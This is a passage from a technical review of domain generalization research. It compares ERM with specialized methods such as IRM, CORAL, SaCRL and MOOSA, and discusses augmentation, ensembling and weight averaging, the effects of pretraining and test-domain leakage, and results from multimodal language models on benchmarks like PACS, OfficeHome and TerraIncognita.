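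Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions under which a test exposes such a model, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the datasets they examined from DomainBed and WILDS show accuracy on the line. According to Stanford HAI's summary, they recommend preferring datasets without accuracy on the line, being wary of averages over several datasets, and looking for selection rules that reflect the intended use. A later abstract of *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* suggests building tests around natural interventions, such as a pandemic.

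A benchmark's average can also hide a harmful shift. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched the test sets of widely used benchmarks for groups of examples on which models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse. They found such groups, some containing more than half of a test set. A search like this is likely to turn up something, so it matters that the examples in each group also resembled each other in content.

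This criticism weakens the evidence against specialized methods without providing evidence for them. A better benchmark would not fix the theoretical problems with IRM. ERM is still a sensible choice for someone whose new domains resemble those in DomainBed.

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) similarly argues that specialized methods should do well when the spurious signal is simple and changes strongly between domains, as colour does in Colored MNIST, and less well with the subtler shifts of the other DomainBed datasets. Even in the paper's own version of Colored MNIST, IRM only slightly outperformed ERM, scoring 72 against 69 per cent with 500 training examples and 91 against 90 per cent with 2,000.

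AI research agents have also gained more over ERM on Colored MNIST than on OfficeHome. In *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026), six agents running on GPT-5.4 achieved average gains of 6.7 to 24.5 points on Colored MNIST, over a baseline of 28.7 per cent and with wide variation between runs, but only 0.5 to 1.4 points on OfficeHome.

### When information about the domain helps

In 2023, Deshmukh, Gouk and colleagues organized a workshop at the machine learning conference ICLR called *What do we need for successful domain generalization?* General-purpose methods had failed to beat ERM consistently, and the organizers conjectured that such methods need additional information, such as a description of each domain, a second type of input, or knowledge of which properties stay the same across domains.

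Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, work out when a description of the domain can help. In PACS, the style of an image does not change its correct label, so a single classifier could be the best possible one in all four styles. In that case, telling the classifier the style cannot lower the smallest achievable error, and pooling the data, as ERM does, loses nothing in principle. Under posterior drift, the best prediction for the same input differs between domains. For example, two people may disagree about whether a sentence is offensive, so no single answer suits both.

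Let $R_{\text{pool}}$ be the lowest error rate that a classifier can reach from the input alone, and $R_{\text{DI}}$ the lowest it can reach if it also receives the description of the domain. Zhu and colleagues prove that under posterior drift

$$R_{\text{pool}} - R_{\text{DI}} \;\ge\; \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon}{2}$$

Here $\gamma$ is a confidence margin, meaning that for every input and description, the most likely label is more probable than the next by at least $\gamma$. Disagreement is measured by $\epsilon$, meaning that the best predictions from two random descriptions of the same input differ with probability at least $\epsilon$.

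For example, suppose two equally common groups of annotators label sentences as positive or negative. The groups prefer opposite labels on 40 per cent of the sentences, and each group gives its preferred label 80 per cent of the time. On these disputed sentences, a classifier is wrong half the time without the annotator's group as an input, and 20 per cent of the time with it. Including the group therefore lowers the error rate over all sentences by 12 percentage points. The formula, with $\gamma = 0.6$ and $\epsilon = 0.2$, guarantees a reduction of at least 6 points.

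Zhu and colleagues added the description to the input and trained with ERM. On a dataset of sentences that annotators had rated from very negative to very positive, the description was the annotator's profile, including age and region. Adding the profile raised accuracy from 49.1 to 90.5 per cent, while IRM and CORAL, which did not use it when predicting, reached about 48 per cent.

The gain was much smaller on Amazon reviews, where the task was to predict the star ratings given by reviewers not in the training data. Adding 20 other reviews by the same person raised accuracy from 72.2 (±1.1) to 73.4 per cent. On PACS, naming the style added 0.4 to 1.6 points with small pretrained networks and 0 to 0.8 points with large ones, as the theory suggests.

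These results support the workshop's conjecture, but they depend on extra information about the test domain. A reviewer's other texts are unlabelled data from that domain, which strict domain generalization does not allow. Using a profile or the name of a style is a smaller departure from the strict setting, since this information is often available before anyone collects data.

### Comparisons from 2026

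One recent method tries to avoid choosing an invariance in advance. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, introduce SaCRL, which considers three candidates. The features might have the same distribution in every domain, which is roughly what CORAL aims for. They might have the same distribution among examples with the same label. Or the label might depend on the features in the same way everywhere, as in IRM. The method measures how badly the features violate each condition, with scores $V_1$, $V_2$ and $V_3$, and minimizes

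$$\max_{d} R^d + \lambda\,\text{SoftMin}(V_1, V_2, V_3)$$

The first term is the error in the worst training domain (in practice, Behnam and Wang average over the worst half). SoftMin is a smooth version of the minimum, so training concentrates on whichever condition is easiest to satisfy. Behnam and Wang argue that useful features can satisfy the right condition, but must lose information about the label to satisfy a wrong one.

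SaCRL beat ERM by 2.1 points on PACS, 4.4 on VLCS and 3.1 on OfficeHome. These gains are larger than any method's average lead in DomainBed, but Behnam and Wang chose SaCRL's penalty weight by accuracy in the test domain, which is oracle selection, and ERM has no penalty weight to tune. They also kept a pretrained ResNet-18 frozen and trained only a small network on its outputs, so SaCRL reached only 64.3 per cent on PACS, while ERM reached 85.5 in DomainBed with a larger, fine-tuned network.

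SaCRL's advantage disappeared in Behnam and Wang's one check with a fine-tuned network, which used the photographs of PACS as the hidden domain. SaCRL scored 95.0 per cent, ERM 95.1 and IRM 95.2. Behnam and Wang point out that the photographs resemble the pretraining data and leave little room for improvement. Their explanation is fair, since SaCRL gained only 0.8 points on photographs even with the frozen network, but a check on sketches would have been more informative. On Colored MNIST, SaCRL had 45.2 per cent accuracy and ERM 27.2, both below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

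A larger comparison covers inputs that combine several kinds of data, such as video and sound. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks on 95 combinations of training and test domains to compare ERM with eight specialized methods. They used training-domain validation throughout and gave each method its default hyperparameters and ten random settings. Some of their results, as average accuracies in per cent, are:

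| Task | What differs between domains | ERM | Best specialized method | Model trained on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking actions, from video and audio (EPIC-Kitchens) | Kitchen | 59.8 | 64.9 (MBCD) | 71.1 |
| Actions, from video and audio (HAC) | Humans, animals or cartoons | 68.9 | 71.0 (MOOSA) | 92.8 |
| Motor faults, from vibration and sound | Operating conditions | 69.9 | 78.2 (MOOSA) | 99.9 |
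| Positive or negative sentiment, from video, audio and text | Data collection | 65.6 | 66.6 (MOOSA) | 75.2 |

Dong and colleagues describe the gains over ERM as marginal. This is true of the sentiment task, but the gains of 5 points on cooking actions and 8 on motor faults are well above any in DomainBed's averages. Dong and colleagues also stress that no method is best everywhere. MBCD performed best on cooking actions but came last on motor faults, slightly behind ERM.

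Still, a method can beat ERM reliably without always coming first. MOOSA's average accuracy was 1.0 to 8.3 points higher than ERM's in all ten comparisons (four combinations of inputs on each of the two video datasets, plus the other two tasks). CMRF and JAT also beat ERM in all ten. On this evidence, a developer working with several kinds of input has good reason to try MOOSA, even though it is about 22 points behind a model trained on the test domain for both HAC and motor faults.

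It is less clear that the gains come from finding what stays the same across domains. MOOSA trains the network on extra tasks, such as reconstructing the features of one input from those of another, and balances the influence of the different inputs. MBCD sometimes drops an input during training so that the network does not depend too heavily on it. On EPIC-Kitchens, MBCD also beat ERM when both were trained on only one kitchen, with 57.0 per cent against 51.3. A method cannot compare domains when it trains on only one, so that gain probably comes from using the video and sound together better.

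## Data augmentation, ensembling and pretraining

Data augmentation, ensembling and pretraining can raise accuracy in an unseen domain without adding a term to the training loss that penalizes differences between the training domains. Augmentation changes the training images, ensembling combines several trained networks, and pretraining gives the network better initial weights. All three work with ERM, so they improve the baseline that specialized methods have to beat.

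### Changing the training images

Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the images while keeping their labels. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, for example, used random crops, flips and colour changes in DomainBed. A photo of a coyote still shows a coyote after any of these changes, so a network trained on the copies should rely less on framing or colour. This should help in an unseen domain if it differs from the training domains in similar ways.

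To measure the effect, they trained ERM with and without augmentation, using two sizes of network. The accuracies in per cent were:

| Dataset | ResNet-18, original images | ResNet-18, augmented | ResNet-50, original images | ResNet-50, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 75.8 | 75.8 | 78.6 | 77.5 |
| PACS | 79.6 | 79.1 | 83.2 | 85.5 |
| OfficeHome | 61.0 | 60.0 | 67.7 | 66.5 |
| TerraIncognita | 35.0 | 40.0 | 41.5 | 46.1 |
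| DomainNet | 35.8 | 35.3 | 41.4 | 40.9 |

TerraIncognita was the only dataset on which augmentation improved both networks, by 5.0 and 4.6 points. A likely reason is that camera traps differ in lighting and in how close the animals come, and colour shifts and random crops partly imitate these differences. Augmentation slightly lowered both networks' average over the other four datasets.

Data augmentation raised ResNet-50's average accuracy over all seven DomainBed datasets from 66.0 to 66.6 per cent. That understates the effect a little, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did not augment the MNIST images. Over the five datasets in the table, the gain is 0.8 points. The networks had also learned from augmented images during pretraining, and the comparison does not measure any gain from that earlier augmentation.

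Inter-domain mixup blends two images from different domains, say 70 per cent of a photo of a dog and 30 per cent of a sketch of a horse, and blends their labels in the same proportions. In DomainBed, its average accuracy with training-domain validation was 66.7 per cent, against 66.6 for ERM. It scored 1.6 points higher than ERM on OfficeHome and 1.7 points lower on DomainNet.

These changes are generic, and a developer who knows what will differ between domains can choose much better ones. For example, removing the colour from Colored MNIST worked better than IRM. Giving every digit a random colour should have much the same effect. For Rotated MNIST, the developer can rotate the digits randomly, but the angles must stay well below 180 degrees, where a 6 becomes a 9.

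The difficulty with data augmentation is knowing which properties don't matter for the label. Random colour shifts might help a classifier work across different cameras, but they could make one worse at telling ripe fruit from unripe.

### Averaging predictions

The simplest ensemble consists of several separately trained networks whose predictions the developer averages. Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, use a formula from earlier work on ensembles to explain when this helps. If $M$ networks come from the same training procedure with different random choices, the expected squared error of their average prediction is

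$$\text{bias}^2 + \frac{1}{M}\,\text{variance} + \frac{M-1}{M}\,\text{covariance}$$

Bias is the error that remains after averaging the predictions of all possible training runs. Variance measures how much individual runs vary around that average, and covariance measures how much two runs tend to err in the same direction.

Suppose the variance is 1 and the covariance is 0.4. A single network's error is then the squared bias plus 1. Averaging six networks reduces the 1 to 0.5, and averaging 20 reduces it to $0.05 + 0.38 = 0.43$. Adding networks can't reduce it below 0.4, so after the first few, making the networks more different from each other helps more than adding more of them.

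Ramé and colleagues connect these terms to two kinds of shift. When the test images look unlike the training images, the training data constrain the predictions less, so separate runs disagree more and the variance grows. Averaging reduces this variance. When the relation between input and label changes, the bias grows, and averaging does not reduce it. For example, twenty networks that have all learned to use colour in Colored MNIST will agree on the wrong answer. Ensembling therefore cannot replace IRM on the problem IRM was designed for, but that problem is rare in the other DomainBed datasets.

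In *Ensemble of Averages*, Arpit, Wang and colleagues (2021) compared ensembles of six networks with single networks. They trained every network with ERM and used training-domain validation. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over the five datasets without MNIST. The moving average combines weights from a single run and is described below.

| Network and pretraining data | ERM | Ensemble | Moving average | Ensemble of moving averages |
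|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 64.0 | 66.8 | 66.5 | 68.0 |
| ResNeXt-50, 1 billion images | 67.7 | 71.1 | 71.6 | 72.7 |
| RegNetY-16GF, 3.6 billion images | 70.6 | 74.7 | 75.6 | 76.6 |

These averages cover five datasets, so they are not comparable with DomainBed's averages over seven. Without the two MNIST datasets, ERM's average in DomainBed falls from 66.6 to 63.3 per cent, slightly below the 64.0 here. On the same five datasets, CORAL beat ERM by 1.3 points in DomainBed, less than half the ensemble's 2.8-point gain with ResNet-50. The ensemble's gain grew to 3.4 and 4.1 points with the stronger pretrained networks.

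The main drawback is cost. Six networks take six times as much computation for every prediction, as well as six training runs.

### Averaging weights

Weight averaging avoids the extra computation at prediction time by averaging the parameters of several networks to form one network. This can fail because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. For example, a tiny network that multiplies its input by $w$ and then by $v$ doubles the input if $w=1$ and $v=2$, and also if $w=-1$ and $v=-2$. Averaging these two sets of weights gives $w=v=0$, so the resulting network always outputs zero.

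Averaging nearby weights avoids this problem. The settings $(1, 2)$ and $(1.2, 1.8)$ multiply the input by 2 and 2.16, or 2.08 on average. The averaged weights, $(1.1, 1.9)$, multiply it by 2.09. In general, the difference between averaging weights and averaging predictions shrinks with the square of the distance between the networks. Ramé and colleagues therefore add a fourth term to the error formula for this distance.

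A single training run can supply nearby weights. SWAD, which Junbum Cha and colleagues introduced in 2021, averages the weights over a continuous stretch of the run, with the start and end chosen from the validation loss. It scored 66.9 per cent in Arpit and colleagues' comparison with ResNet-50, about the same as the ensemble of six. Their own moving average starts soon after training begins and includes every later step. It does not need SWAD's three extra hyperparameters and scored only 0.4 points lower.

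Averaging also makes it easier to select a checkpoint within a run. On TerraIncognita, the rank correlation between a checkpoint's validation accuracy and its accuracy at the hidden location was between 0.03 and 0.30 with ordinary training, depending on the location, and between 0.52 and 0.90 with the moving average. Validation accuracy remained a poor way to choose between separate runs.

Weight averaging also improves accuracy on domains seen in training. When Arpit and colleagues pooled all four OfficeHome styles and tested on other images in the same styles, the moving average raised accuracy from 77.1 to 83.6 per cent. This gain of 6.5 points is larger than the 4.0 points it added for styles held out of training. Weight averaging seems to produce a better classifier in general, which then also does better on unseen domains.

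Ramé and colleagues' method, DiWA, averages the weights of networks from different training runs. These networks are more varied than checkpoints from one run, so their covariance is lower, but their weights are also further apart. All runs must start from the same pretrained weights, because fine-tuned copies of one network usually stay in a region where weights between theirs also have low error. The runs' hyperparameters also must not differ too much. When Ramé and colleagues used extreme hyperparameters or gave the runs different initial classifiers, the averaged network could be worse than the networks it combined.

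With 20 runs, DiWA averaged 66.8 per cent on the five datasets, close to the 67.1 of an ensemble of the same size. A single network scored 64.6. DiWA's best result was 68.0 per cent, with 60 runs that all started from a classifier already fitted to the pretrained features. DomainBed's search already trains 60 networks for each method and hidden domain, so DiWA uses runs that the search would otherwise discard.

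DiWA also suggests that specialized methods can help when combined with ERM, even if none is much better on its own. With the art images of OfficeHome as the hidden domain, averaging 60 ERM runs gave 67.7 per cent accuracy, while averaging 60 runs divided among ERM, mixup and CORAL gave 69.1, probably because the three kinds of training make different mistakes.

Cha and colleagues argue that weight averaging succeeds because it finds flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights don't increase the loss much. Ramé and colleagues doubt this, because an optimizer that seeks flat regions directly does worse than weight averaging in unseen domains. Their account, based on variance, also explains why weight averaging fails on Colored MNIST.

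### Starting from a stronger network

Replacing ResNet-18 with ResNet-50 raised DomainBed's average accuracy over seven datasets by 3.7 points, and its average over the five datasets not based on MNIST by about 5 points. Both networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so this measures the effect of a larger network. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that ImageNet accuracy is the main influence on domain generalization for such pretrained networks.

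More pretraining data helps too. In Arpit and colleagues' comparison, ERM averaged 67.7 per cent with a ResNeXt-50 pretrained on a billion Instagram images, against 64.0 with a ResNet-50, which has about as many parameters. Many recent methods start from CLIP, a model trained to match hundreds of millions of web images with their captions. It can classify an image without further training by comparing it with short texts such as "a photo of a dog". *Preserving Domain Generalization in Fine-Tuning via Joint Parameter Selection* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists an average of 72.2 per cent for ERM with a CLIP network, against 64.2 with ResNet-50.

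Fine-tuning can undo some of this benefit. If a pretrained parameter already suits the unseen domain, adjusting it to the training domains may make it worse. Pan and colleagues therefore freeze almost the whole network. They compute how strongly the loss in each training domain depends on each parameter, then update only the parameters that matter in every domain, excluding those whose gradients differ most between domains. On OfficeHome, updating about 500 of 86 million parameters gave 84.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 78.5 per cent for full fine-tuning.

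The four versions tested differ in how many layers they can change. Over five datasets, the best averaged 76.4 per cent and the worst 75.1, so the advantage over full fine-tuning doesn't depend on picking the best version afterwards.

### Whether the test domain is still unseen

If the pretraining data contain millions of sketches and cartoons, the sketches in PACS are not new to the network, even when they are held out of fine-tuning. The score may then measure how well a method preserves what the network learned in pretraining, and show little about what the network learned from the training domains.

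Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, found signs of this even with ImageNet. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with training only the last layer, which leaves the pretrained features unchanged. The pretrained features did best where the test images resembled ImageNet. On OfficeHome, training only the last layer gave 67.9 per cent and full fine-tuning 65.5. On PACS, training only the last layer was slightly better for photographs (97.7 against 97.4 per cent) but far worse for sketches (45.9 against 77.1).

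Yu and colleagues then switched to self-supervised pretraining, which uses the ImageNet images without their labels. On OfficeHome the order reversed, and full fine-tuning scored 57.3 per cent against 43.4 for training the last layer alone. They conclude that labelled pretraining leaks information about the test domain, and recommend self-supervised weights for comparing methods.

The reversal is weaker evidence than it looks, because self-supervised features can be useful and still need adjusting before a single layer can use them. A low score from training only the last layer doesn't show that the features contain little information about the test domain. With one kind of self-supervised pretraining, training only the last layer reached 7.5 per cent accuracy on OfficeHome, while full fine-tuning reached 53.8 per cent.

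The choice of pretraining does change the ranking of methods, though. On Yu and colleagues' five datasets, which include the larger NICO++ in place of TerraIncognita, CORAL beat ERM by 1.3 points with the usual ResNet-50, 2.1 points with a self-supervised ResNet-50, and 0.1 points with a self-supervised vision transformer, a different type of network. SWAD came first each time, 2.0 to 3.3 points ahead of ERM.

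In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) measured how closely a version of CLIP trained on 400 million web images matched each test image to the text for its correct label before any fine-tuning. This alignment predicted accuracy after fine-tuning well, but the presence of a similar-looking image in the pretraining data predicted it only weakly. Learning to connect such images with the right words therefore seems to matter more than having seen them.

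They removed the images with the lowest scores, many of which had wrong labels, and those with the highest, which often had the label written in them. They divided the rest into a well-aligned and a poorly aligned group. These are average accuracies in per cent over the five datasets:

| Model | Well aligned | Poorly aligned |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| ERM | 71.1 | 47.0 |
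| CORAL | 70.6 | 45.8 |
| Moving average of weights | 79.8 | 53.0 |
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| Model trained on all domains, including the test domain | 91.0 | 75.8 |

CLIPood, the best single method overall, averages the fine-tuned weights with the original ones and uses what CLIP learned from text to guide training. It trailed a model trained on the test domain by 6.3 points on well-aligned images and 18.7 points on poorly aligned ones. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly exploit pretraining and learn few new features that generalize.

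That conclusion is a little too strong. Poorly aligned images are harder for every model, often because the object is small or the scene is crowded. About two thirds of the 18.7-point shortfall comes from TerraIncognita. CLIPood beat ERM by 10 points on these images, so better fine-tuning helps there too.

ERM did worse than CLIP without fine-tuning in both groups. On the full test sets it averaged 65.5 per cent, 6.7 points below the figure of 72.2 that Pan and colleagues list for ERM with the same type of network. The two figures come from different pretrained weights and training settings, and Teterwak and colleagues used recommended hyperparameters instead of tuning them. Full fine-tuning of a strong network is evidently a less dependable baseline than it was with ResNet-50.

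Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested for leakage more directly in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* by removing sketches, cartoons and similar styles from the web images before pretraining. According to Teterwak and colleagues, this work showed that having test domains in the pretraining data substantially affects domain generalization scores. A high score with CLIP on PACS or DomainNet is therefore useful to someone who needs to classify sketches, but it is poor evidence that the model would handle a style missing from the web.

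### Multimodal language models

The latest work applies language models that accept images to the same datasets. *Reasoning-Driven Multimodal LLMs for Domain Generalization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from InternVL3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Without fine-tuning, this model averaged 78.5 per cent accuracy across PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome and TerraIncognita, compared with 68.9 per cent for ERM with ResNet-50 in DomainBed. Nearly all of this advantage came from the first three datasets. On TerraIncognita, InternVL3-8B scored 46.8 per cent and ERM scored 46.1 per cent.

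Xu and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to write out its reasoning before naming the class. GPT-4o, a larger model, wrote the first examples of reasoning without seeing the labels. In later rounds, they trained the model on its own reasoning, keeping only the examples that ended in the right answer. Throughout, they also trained it to give the label directly. The average rose to 86.9 per cent.

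Most of the gain on TerraIncognita came without reasoning. Fine-tuning on plain labels, which is essentially ERM applied to a language model, raised accuracy from 46.8 to 66.7 per cent, and the full method reached 70.7. Training on GPT-4o's reasoning alone gave 64.6, less than plain labels. These results only modestly support Lopez-Paz's hope that written reasoning can supply what labels lack, but his proposal concerns comparing several answers, which Xu and colleagues did not test.

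Dong and colleagues compared methods for video and sound, including five foundation models that they did not train on the task. The results depended strongly on the kind of shift. On HAC, the largest CLIP model averaged 91.1 per cent, 20 points above the best specialized method and less than 2 points below a model trained on the test domain. On cartoons alone, CLIP scored 83.9 per cent and ERM 53.4.

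On EPIC-Kitchens, a set of cooking videos filmed from the cook's point of view, the best foundation model scored 39.7 per cent, compared with 59.8 for ERM. That model was the smaller of two versions of Qwen2.5-VL. The larger one scored 35.7, and CLIP scored at most 33.0. Web images probably cover cartoon animals much better than they cover the small hand movements that distinguish cooking actions. These foundation models also cannot process some of the other data in the comparison, such as motor vibrations.

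The EPIC-Kitchens result shows that these models needed training for the task, but it doesn't show that they are a bad starting point. Qwen2.5-VL dates from early 2025, and Dong and colleagues did not fine-tune it. InternVL3-8B also did poorly on TerraIncognita until Xu and colleagues trained it on labelled images from the other cameras, which raised its score by 20 points.
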